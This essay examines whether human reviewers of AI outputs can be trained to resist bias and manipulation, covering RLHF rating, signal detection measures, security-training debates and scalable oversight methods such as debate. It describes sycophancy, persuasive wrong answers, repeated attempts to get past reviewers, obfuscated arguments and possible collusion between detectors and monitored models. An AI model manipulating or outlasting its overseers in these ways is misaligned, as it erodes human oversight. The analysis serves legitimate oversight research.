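# Can human reviewers of AI outputs be trained to resist cognitive bias and manipulation?

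## What reviewers of AI outputs do, how they go wrong, and how training is measured

A human reviewer of AI outputs may rate an answer so that the developer can train the model on the rating, check an answer before someone relies on it, or approve an action before the system carries it out. Both developers and legislators depend on this work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

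Some of the mistakes reviewers make are systematic errors of judgement, which psychologists call cognitive biases. AI systems can also produce content that is persuasive but wrong, by accident or by design. Employers can try to train reviewers to resist both. On one view, though, these weaknesses are universal and barely respond to training, so protection would have to come from tools and procedures. Testing that view takes care, because "review", "bias" and "training" each cover several things, and because a course can change a reviewer's verdicts without improving them.

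### Three reviewing jobs

Rating answers is the job closest to the making of the model. A rater might read a question about how much notice a tenant must give, compare two chatbot answers and mark the better one. The developer uses many such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns one from people's preferences, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices, and it gives every answer a score r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

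P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

The reward model learns only from raters' choices. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73 per cent of the time, the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher and training pushes the chatbot towards it. Using many raters largely cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not errors that raters share. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the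 sources of shared error.

Reviewers check advice later, when somebody is about to act on it. Johann Laux, in a podcast from the University of Oxford (2026), gives the example of a trained radiologist or oncologist who checks an AI system's recommendation. She has her own evidence, and a patient bears the consequences of her decision. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) separate two judgements in such decisions, one about the case and one about the machine. The radiologist has to judge whether the scan shows a tumour and whether the system's finding deserves trust. When the recommendation is already on the screen, these judgements merge, because a positive finding from the system can change how much evidence she wants before she agrees that there is a tumour.

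Approving actions is the newest job. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent requests permission to delete a folder. As Mitchell and colleagues stress, the programmer is now both user and overseer, so she wants the task finished but must also foresee what the deletion might break. After enough requests, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Her approvals may also become training data, which makes her job similar to a rater's.

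Some developers have begun to automate routine approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced permission prompts by default in new sessions of the company's coding agent on individual and team plans since August 2026. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands decisions back to the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

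Reviewing gets harder when the AI system knows more than the reviewer. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people correctly judge the work of AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The methods try to reduce such a judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. For example, another AI model may assist the judge, or two strong models may argue against each other while the judge decides which is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible "dependency trap" in this research, in which people want help from AI where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet confidence in that help has to come from human judgement.

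### Biased reviewers and misleading outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might notice a shadow on a scan but dismiss it because the system did not mark it. Relying on a machine is not always a bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the reviewer has no evidence of her own, it is sensible to accept its answer.

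Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes, and it occurs with or without a machine. A rater who believes in a certain diet will be less critical of an answer that praises it and will check its sources less. The two biases can also reinforce each other. Recchia and colleagues remark that even highly trained judges may assume that a model is very competent because they are being paid to evaluate it. Judges who assume this will then tend to favour evidence that confirms it.

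The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people. A reviewer may accept everything in a lecture on automation bias but think that only her colleagues needed it. People who feel immune have little reason to change how they work. They also judge their own progress poorly, so reviewers' questionnaire answers saying that a course made them more vigilant are weak evidence that it did.

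Much misleading content is innocent error. For example, a chatbot may cite a nonexistent court case in the same tone as a real one, and it would do so for any reader. Such inventions are called hallucinations.

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. Sycophantic errors lean towards the reader's own opinion, where confirmation bias makes them hardest to notice. RLHF is a likely cause, because models trained to satisfy human raters learn that agreement is rewarded. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation, but infers it from the models' behavior because the study had no access to their internals. The paper also describes a risk for reviewers who check an answer by asking the model to reconsider it. A model that treats every challenge as a sign of error may abandon a correct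 answer when the reviewer is mistaken.

Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness in judgement rather than giving good reasons. It requires a person or system that is trying to achieve a result, such as a fraudster who sets up a chatbot to sell a worthless investment with false urgency, or an AI system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that the target lacks full awareness or understanding of what is happening, and it defines persuasion more widely, to include rational argument. The difference matters for training because a reviewer who learned to resist all persuasion would resist good arguments too.

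The line between innocent error and manipulation is not sharp. Flattery exploits a weakness whether or not anyone intended it, and a reviewer often cannot tell from a single conversation whether someone did. But only a manipulator can find out what reviewers are taught and change tactics in response.

### What "training" can mean

Training can fix only problems with the reviewer. Successful monitoring starts with noticing the relevant cues, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several reasons why people miss them. Some are problems with the work, such as a badly designed screen or too little time, and others are problems with the reviewer's attention, motivation or training.

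An employer has several options for that second group, most of which people call training. A lesson explains a bias or a trick, perhaps in an hour with examples, and the reviewer must later remember to apply it. In practice with feedback, she judges, say, fifty outputs and learns after each one whether she was right. This takes longer and requires somebody who knows the right answers. Debiasing training may use either or both, and is meant to reduce a person's systematic errors of judgement. The main uncertainty is transfer, meaning whether a trained skill carries over to tasks, subjects or tricks that the training didn't cover.

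A warning just before the task relies much less on memory. A one-line warning above the answer that the system is sometimes wrong takes seconds to read, though its effect may end when the line is removed. Inoculation combines a warning about a manipulative technique with a weak example of it, both given before people encounter the real thing.

Employers can spend the same money on selecting able people or on training them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of people who typically take on oversight. Domain experts already have the background to judge an output, and oversight experts have learned to detect AI failures. An employer can hire domain experts or teach people to become oversight experts. The effects of selection can also be mistaken for those of training. Suppose that five of ten reviewers score 1 on some scale of skill and the other five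 score 2. If they all take a course and only the better five pass the final exam and stay on the team, the team's average rises from 1.5 to 2 even though nobody has learned anything. A fair trial therefore assigns people to the course at random and counts everyone who started it.

### Telling better judgement from greater suspicion

A reviewer who rejects more outputs after a course may have become better at spotting errors, or only more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, provides separate measures of her overall suspicion and her discrimination, which is how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it as a framework for people who oversee AI.

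The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong outputs seem worse on average, but impressions vary, so some good outputs look dubious and some wrong ones look fine. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for good outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects any output that seems more wrong than a certain threshold, called the criterion. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion increases both. The reviewer can get more hits without more false alarms only by judging outputs better, which reduces the overlap between the curves.

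The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Half of the area under the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. A tenth lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so z(0.1) = −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from good ones. A separate measure, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], describes the reviewer's bar for rejecting an output. It is 0 for a neutral reviewer, positive for one who is reluctant to reject and negative for one who is inclined to reject.

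Suppose a reviewer judges 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. She rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the 80 good ones. Her hit rate is 0.50 and her false alarm rate is 0.10, so d′ = 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. She also accepts the other 72 good outputs, so 82 of her verdicts are correct. The table compares her results with what she might achieve after either of two training courses.

| | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Good outputs rejected (of 80) | d′ | c | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
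|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 10 | 8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 82 |
| After course A | 14 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 74 |
| After course B | 14 | 8 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86 |

Only course B improved her judgement. Course A lowered her bar for rejecting outputs, so she catches four more errors but also rejects more good outputs. (The value of c falls after course B too, although she treats good outputs exactly as before, because c measures the bar from the midpoint between the curves, and that midpoint has moved.) On a test made up entirely of wrong outputs, she would score 14 out of 20 after either course. Researchers still make the mistake of testing only one kind of item surprisingly often, according to the entry on signal detection in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science.

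Counting correct verdicts ranks the courses properly in this example, but the count depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. A reviewer who accepts everything without reading it gets 80 verdicts right, far more than the graduate of course A. If half of the outputs were wrong, the same hit and false alarm rates would give 70 per cent correct before course A and 72.5 per cent after it, so the course would seem to have helped. d′ would be the same with either mix.

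Making reviewers more suspicious can still be worthwhile. Course A leads them to catch four more errors but make twelve more needless rejections, which is an improvement wherever a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a needless rejection. But an employer may be able to get the same result without a course, by telling reviewers to reject more. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists were once told to go through all images with a low bar for calling them positive, then recheck the positive ones with a high bar. Leniency can also be right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from AI: a leaning towards acceptance improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do damage when the person is more accurate.

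The measure is independent of the bar only if both curves are normal and equally wide, so the small drop from 1.28 to 1.20 after course A does not prove that the course did harm. Chance also matters in samples this small. A reviewer whose true hit rate is one half will catch 14 or more of 20 errors about 6 per cent of the time, so a real trial needs many reviewers or many more outputs.

Raters who choose between two answers don't need to set a bar for accepting an answer, so their share of correct choices measures discrimination. That share equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The reviewer in the example, shown one good and one wrong output side by side, would pick the good one 82 per cent of the time before any course, 80 per cent after course A and 90 per cent after course B.

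All of these calculations require knowing which outputs are wrong. For factual answers, trials can use questions with settled answers. For unfair outputs, researchers must first choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues note. For work that no expert can judge, there may be no answer key, so researchers have to test reviewers instead on questions that someone else can answer but the reviewers cannot.

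## The argument that people cannot be trained and defences must be technical

The case against relying on trained reviewers has grown up in two fields. Computer-security experts have argued for two decades about whether to teach office workers to spot malicious links. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry about the people whose judgement those systems learn from. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

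1. Everyone shares the weaknesses that misleading content exploits.
2. Knowing about a weakness does not remove it.
3. An attacker can adapt faster than an employer can rewrite a course.
4. An attacker needs to succeed only once.
5. Therefore money and effort belong in technical defences, meaning protection built into tools, procedures or the AI system itself.

Its defenders tend to state two or three of the premises and go straight to the conclusion.

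### Who makes the argument

Marcus Ranum, a computer-security expert, attacked user training in a 2005 editorial. The blogger pmelson (2007), who disagrees with him, sums up his position in *Getting Security Training Right* as "If it was going to work, it would have worked by now". The best-known critic of user training is Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer. In *IT Security* (2009), he wrote that security systems that depend on users doing the right thing "are doomed to fail". In *Security Design* (2016), he wrote, "We must stop trying to fix the user to achieve security." He prefers software that updates itself, and "sandboxes" that seal a program off from the rest of the computer, so that a careless click does no harm.

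His reasons are in an earlier essay, *Security Awareness Training* (2013). People are bad at giving up something now for an abstract benefit later, and they can rarely trace a break-in to anything they did. The threats also keep changing. If four-fifths of a company's employees learn to avoid suspicious links, attackers still get in through the other fifth.

Schneier still thinks people can be trained in some things. He says driving lessons work because a car's controls have barely changed in decades, and HIV prevention works because the rules are simple and the danger is obvious. Hand washing is just as simple, but people neglect it because the risk is low and they cannot link an illness to the one time they forgot. He would also spend training money on software developers, who can learn expertise in a changing field. A reviewer of AI outputs is like the developers in that judging outputs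 is her job, whereas security interrupts an office worker's job. But like people who forget to wash their hands, she may never find out which of her approvals did harm.

In AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Its twentieth point begins, "Human operators are fallible, breakable, and manipulable." Yudkowsky adds that raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns faithfully from their ratings learns the errors too. The forum post *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes this point to question it.

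Other alignment researchers write of "human safety problems" and compare people with machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to cause a mistake. People may likewise judge sensibly in familiar situations but badly in strange ones, or when an argument has been built to mislead them. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) gives the comparison some support, reporting that adversarial examples made for image models also affect human perception. Sceptics answer that people, unlike image models, can stop and reason when something seems wrong. That helps, but a wrong argument can still be very persuasive, and careful reasoning sometimes errs in the same direction as gut feeling.

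### Shared weaknesses, unequal people

People can share a weakness but have it to different degrees. Suppose that five of ten reviewers approve persuasive wrong answers 10 per cent of the time and the other five do so 50 per cent of the time, for an average of 30 per cent. An employer who gives the riskiest outputs to the better five cuts the error rate on those outputs by two-thirds without training anyone. This works only if the employer can measure the difference between reviewers, the difference holds across subject areas, and the attacker cannot choose the reviewer.

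The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier disputes that people are easy to fool. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, summarises Mercier's evidence that campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have mostly failed, because people are sceptical of new claims, especially ones that contradict their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. The review *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* does not consider it easy for a misaligned or misused AI system to manipulate people reliably, though it calls for more research on long-term influence from AI companions.

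Mercier's evidence counts against the idea that anyone can be persuaded of anything, but it is less reassuring about reviewers. A voter who hears a slogan already has opinions that make persuasion harder, whereas a reviewer who reads a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar point of tax law may have none. She also reads the answer alone, and it addresses her exact question.

Maynard gives another reason why the usual defences might fail. People monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. They notice hesitation, ask themselves whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and recall whether the speaker has been right before. If nothing prompts doubt, they provisionally accept what they hear. Among people, these cues are informative because they take effort to produce. Somebody who explains a technical subject fluently has usually studied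 it, and somebody who attends patiently to another person's problem usually cares about it. A language model produces fluency and patience with almost no effort, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals". The model really is fluent, but its fluency is no evidence of understanding. The model also has no visible motive, such as a sales commission, to put the listener on guard.

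This is a hypothesis, and it concerns assistants designed to be helpful, not systems that set out to manipulate. It probably describes a casual user better than a reviewer, who knows from the start that her task is to find fault. Maynard also points out that much human scepticism is learned. For example, people came to discount advertisements over the twentieth century. They can learn to do the same with AI only if its wrong answers contain cues they can pick up. If right and wrong answers look exactly alike, then d′, the measure of how well a reviewer tells them apart, is zero for anyone who only reads them, and practice in reading will not raise it. A course could still teach reviewers to look for evidence outside the answer.

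### Why knowing about a bias is not enough

The bias blind spot makes self-correction hard because people check themselves for bias by examining their conscious reasons, which may not reveal it. Suppose the rater who believes in a certain diet has preferred an answer that praises it, and a colleague asks whether her belief influenced her. She recalls that the answer was clear and cited two studies. Those were real reasons, but her belief had already led her to read the studies less critically than she would have read studies on the other side. She concludes that she was fair, and further reflection only gives her more reasons of the same kind. When her colleague prefers answers that match his own opinions, she sees that pattern but not his reasons, so she calls him biased.

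A reviewer who accepts that she is biased still does not know by how much, and may overcorrect. A record of her verdicts is more useful than introspection. If she finds that she approved nine of twenty wrong answers that agreed with her and three of twenty that disagreed with her, she knows the direction of her bias and roughly its size.

The premise that knowing about a bias does not remove it is largely true of lectures, but it does not follow that training fails. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person now knows to use a ruler. Reviewers can learn similar habits, such as writing down their own answer before reading the AI's, and controlled trials have found that some kinds of debiasing training reduce errors.

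*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that many manipulation techniques work below conscious awareness and so are hard to detect even with training. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security* (2026), Schneier endorses a similar account by K. Melton, who describes the mind in computing terms. A fast, automatic layer interprets what people perceive and can trigger behaviour before a slower, sceptical layer responds. Several readers objected to the comparison between brains and computers, and Melton's account classifies attacks without measuring how often they work. It fits a programmer who clicks "approve" by reflex better than a lawyer who spends an hour on a contract. A reviewer can also sometimes avoid being fooled by a trick without detecting it. If she looks up every court case that a chatbot cites, she will find the invented one however persuasive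 the answer is.

Ranum's remark that training would have worked by now holds only if employers have tried it properly. Dark Reading's *A counterpoint to Bruce Schneier's recent post on security awareness training* argues that they have not. It distinguishes real awareness work from a ten-minute annual video that satisfies auditors, followed by a test of what employees remember shortly afterwards. The objection is fair, but a defender of training can explain away any failure by saying that the course was bad. Large field trials of phishing training have often found only small effects.

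### An attacker who adapts

An attacker can change a trick in an afternoon. An employer who wants to give 500 reviewers a one-hour lesson on the new trick needs somebody to notice it, somebody to write the lesson and 500 hours of the reviewers' working time. A software filter has an advantage because its maker can update every copy overnight.

How much this matters depends on what the course teaches. A list of known tricks goes out of date quickly. Schneier makes the same complaint about security advice, saying that what people heard about passwords ten years ago no longer applies. A habit such as checking claims against an independent source lasts longer, because an attacker must then corrupt the source as well as the answer. Innocent errors do not adapt to a course unless developers keep training the chatbot on the reviewers' ratings. RLHF will then favour whatever errors the reviewers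 still miss, even though nobody intends to fool them.

Some alignment researchers have proposed using AI to reverse the attacker's advantage. Developers would train one model to persuade people of both true and false statements and record when it succeeds. A second model would study the conversations in which people came to believe something false and describe the technique in plain language. Researchers would then test whether people who know about the technique resist it better. If so, reviewers could learn about it before they encountered it at work, and developers could train their products not to use it and build narrow detector models to flag it. Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of models, so that defenders saw new techniques first.

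The most useful techniques to discover would be those that persuade equally well whether a claim is true or false, such as false urgency or quietly changing the meaning of a word mid-argument. Reviewers should still be persuaded by clear proofs and checkable sources, because these help true claims much more than false ones.

The proposal assumes that people can understand and recognise the techniques once somebody points them out. That might not be true of a method that depends on thousands of small adjustments to one person's mood over several months, and short experiments might not find such a method. The proposal also assumes that the persuading model will use its best techniques in the tests, that the detectors will not collude with the models they watch, and that researchers have test statements they know to be true or false. Its most important assumption is that learning to resist a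 technique is about as easy as learning to use it. If resisting is harder, the project will have produced a manual for fraudsters and propagandists. Critics compare it to "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it.

If those assumptions hold, the proposal would weaken the claim that attackers always move first. It would not show that teaching works, so it includes the experiments on people who know a technique and adds detectors, a technical defence.

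### What repeated attempts do to a trained reviewer

Suppose a reviewer approves a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.3, and a course halves this to 0.15. Somebody has a model write ten versions of the answer and submits them one after another. If p is the probability that she approves any one version, she rejects all ten with probability (1 − p)^10. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

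1 − (1 − p)^10.

Suppose a training course cuts a reviewer's error rate from 30% to 15%. Her chance of making at least one error in ten independent reviews falls from 0.97 (1 − 0.7^10) to 0.80 (1 − 0.85^10). Halving her error rate therefore reduces that risk by only about a sixth.

| Versions submitted | Before the course (p = 0.3) | After the course (p = 0.15) | With p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
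| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

To bring the risk over ten attempts down to 5 per cent, the course would have to cut her error rate sixtyfold. It does slow the attacker, who now needs about 22 versions instead of ten for a 97 per cent chance of success. The same search can happen without a human attacker, as when a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one that raters like best. Experiments have found that RLHF can make models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

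The formula assumes that the ten verdicts are independent and that p stays the same. Real attempts can depart from this in either direction. For example, the ten versions may all contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who knows enough to spot it once will spot it every time. In the extreme case, 30 per cent of reviewers would approve every version and 70 per cent would approve none. Ten attempts would then succeed no more often than one, and the course would halve the risk from 0.30 to 0.15. A reviewer who sees all ten versions of one claim should also become suspicious.

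On the other hand, p can rise with each rejection as the attacker learns and the reviewer gets tired. If the trained reviewer's p starts at 0.15 and rises by 0.05 after each rejection, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 99 per cent, which is higher than for an untrained reviewer whose p does not change.

By the same arithmetic, technical defences can make training more effective. If the system locks after three attempts, the risk is 66 per cent with an untrained reviewer and 39 per cent with a trained one. If an automated check instead sees every version first and wrongly passes 30 per cent of them, independently of the reviewer, the risk over ten attempts falls to 61 per cent with the untrained reviewer and 37 per cent with the trained one. In both cases training removes a larger share of the risk than it does with the reviewer alone. But the check's independence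 is also an assumption. If adversarial examples carry over from machines to people, as Sohl-Dickstein reports for images, an answer that the check wrongly passes may be more likely than average to get past the reviewer.

None of these figures include good answers. If the reviewer halved p only by becoming more suspicious, she now also rejects more good answers.

### When one success is enough

Whether a single mistake is decisive depends on the reviewer's job. One mistake can be decisive when approving an agent's actions, because it could let the agent permanently delete a database. Yudkowsky takes this idea furthest in *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that developers must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try" because a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

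For raters, the average matters more. Suppose that raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a right one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards it. If a course cuts the figure to 30 per cent, the right answer scores about 0.85 points higher and training pushes the other way, even though some raters still make the mistake. Schneier draws a similar distinction between HIV prevention, which helps even if only half of the population changes its behaviour, and computer security, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Rating is closer to HIV prevention, although training will still push the chatbot towards wrong answers on questions that most raters continue to get wrong.

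The security consultant Ira Winkler raised a more general objection, replying to Schneier that if one break-in proves training is useless, then "we should abandon security as a whole", because every countermeasure fails sometimes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Senior CSOs discuss simulated attack training for users* reports the exchange, along with Winkler's admission that few awareness programmes measure their results. Winkler is right that this standard would also rule out filters and sandboxes, but that doesn't show training is worth the money. Its value depends on how much risk it removes per pound spent, which neither side can know without measurements.

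### From the premises to technical defences

Even if all four premises were true, technical defences would be the better investment only if they worked better than people do. Schneier's favourite examples, such as updates that install themselves, have a good record because they take the decision away from the user. Many defences proposed for AI outputs instead leave the judgement to another machine-learning model, which can also be fooled. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never become robust against adversarial attack, and recommends work on alignment methods that still function when some of the AI systems involved are vulnerable. The same approach could be applied to people, by assuming that any reviewer will sometimes fail and arranging the work so that a single failure does little damage.

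Some attacks on reviewers have little to do with the AI's output. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats the overseer as a target whom an attacker may deceive, threaten or bribe. It matches countermeasures to attacks, and recommends training against impersonation, coercion and bribery, with clear routes for reporting pressure. A filter on the AI's outputs would not detect a bribe. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) goes further and calls employees "Firewall Zero", the first and most adaptable layer of defence, which can supply judgement that purely technical controls cannot. That reverses Schneier's priorities, but adaptability helps only if people adapt in the right direction, and he complains that they mostly do not.

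Technology can replace more of the reviewer's judgement in some jobs than in others. It can replace much of that judgement when an agent asks for permission to act. A developer can confine the agent to a copy of the project, make deletions reversible and block the most dangerous commands, so it matters much less whether a tired programmer clicks "approve". When a professional checks advice, software can confirm that a cited case exists or that a sum adds up, but somebody still has to decide whether the advice suits this client or patient. Rating is the hardest job to automate because there is no formula for a good answer. An automated rater would need to learn from some human judgement, and would inherit its mistakes. Yudkowsky's point about predictable errors supports better defences here, but those defences cannot consist of removing the people. It also leaves room for training, because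 a teacher may be able to describe errors that are regular enough for a model to learn.

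## What scalable oversight requires of its human judges

Each method of scalable oversight turns a hard question into easier ones in its own way, and each requires the judge to have particular abilities. Training would have to supply these abilities.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge:

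1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and both learn from the result.

After training, the developer can use the answers from step 1 without running a debate, because each AI should have learned to open with an answer it could defend.

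Counting prime numbers shows how the narrowing works. Suppose the first AI claims that there are seven primes between 1 and 16, which is one too many. It must then give a count for each half, and it claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The second AI disputes the upper half. The first AI splits that half too, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the second AI disputes the count for 13 to 16. After two more splits they are arguing about whether 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so the second AI wins. She only had to check some additions and test one number, and twenty splits would be enough to do the same for a range of a million numbers.

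*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI looks for flaws. The second AI says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation, the second disputes a step that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the program.

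The judge does have to wait until the end of the debate to decide. In another example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and a second recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second then mentions an express passport service. A judge who decided as soon as she felt sure could have chosen either place.

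### Why true arguments need an advantage

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The AIs are rewarded only for winning, so whether they learn to be honest depends on how often the judge picks an honest AI over the most convincing liar that training can produce. Her record against clumsy liars is irrelevant. Suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1. If she picks the honest AI 60 per cent of the time, it averages 0.2 points per debate and training encourages honesty. If she picks it 45 per cent of the time, it averages −0.1 points and both AIs will learn to lie.

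*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. An honest AI may lose because its case depends on a premise that both AIs know to be true but the judge rejects. Recchia and colleagues add that an ideal judge would have no prior opinion and not know which side the model under review favours. Real judges often have an opinion and may have already seen the model's answer.

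Debate also requires judges to follow certain rules. A debater can win by exposing a single misleading statement, so the judge must not side with the opponent for making a more moving point elsewhere. She must reward an AI that shows a question cannot be settled, but not one that uses uncertainty as an excuse. In a debate about an advanced proof, she may have to check a logical step whose terms she doesn't know. Instructions and practice could plausibly teach much of this. Belief bias seems harder to train away, because a biased judge thinks she is following the rules.

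Irving and colleagues tested debate only on a small scale, with a computer program as the judge. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two AIs arguing for different digits chose them. This is encouraging, but the AIs could not misrepresent a pixel, and the program had no opinions they could appeal to. Researchers have since run debates with human judges.

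### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, the second AI could always identify which half contained the lie, but this is not always possible. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest AI could claim that such a number has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that each range is empty. The honest AI can show that the claim is false but cannot identify which range contains a factor.

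A debater can win dishonestly by making a long argument with a flaw that is hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to AISI, human debaters in experiments at OpenAI won this way, and also by using ambiguous language. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 99 per cent chance of missing the error. Training the judge would not help much, because the debaters cannot find the flaw either.

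Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving the two AIs different jobs. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error. Early rounds compare the estimator's probabilities with its own later ones, and the last round compares them with a human judgement.

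Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. Doing the same in the next round reduces the error to 0.01. A prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't locate either.

The method also rejects some true arguments. To win, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, one that small errors in the probabilities cannot overturn. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A chain of 20 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. If each step independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain has a 36 per cent chance. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem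 caused by an earlier definition of stability. AISI lists a trial with human participants among the work still to be done. The proof assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct, so the method still needs a good judge.

### Splitting the task and showing the judge less

In amplification, a method closely related to debate, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the AI on the result so that it can help with harder questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with "factored cognition", in which a person also divides a task into parts that each take a manageable time.

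Splitting a task demands more initiative from people than debate does, because in the basic form of amplification a person has to think of the revealing question, while in a debate an AI looks for it. A doctor who splits "Is this drug safe for this patient?" into questions about dose, allergies and other medicines may get three correct answers and still harm the patient because she did not ask about pregnancy.

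A judge must also combine the answers sensibly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that debate and related methods have no good solution for combining correlated evidence. Suppose three answers support a conclusion and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 per cent if they are independent, but 20 per cent if they all rely on the same study. Training could teach people to ask where each answer came from, though a model may not reveal this.

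Paul Christiano proposed using the same kind of splitting to protect people from manipulation. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he notes that a group is no safer than one person if the same clever argument works on everyone in it. He would therefore break each request into pieces too simple to contain such an argument and show each person only one piece.

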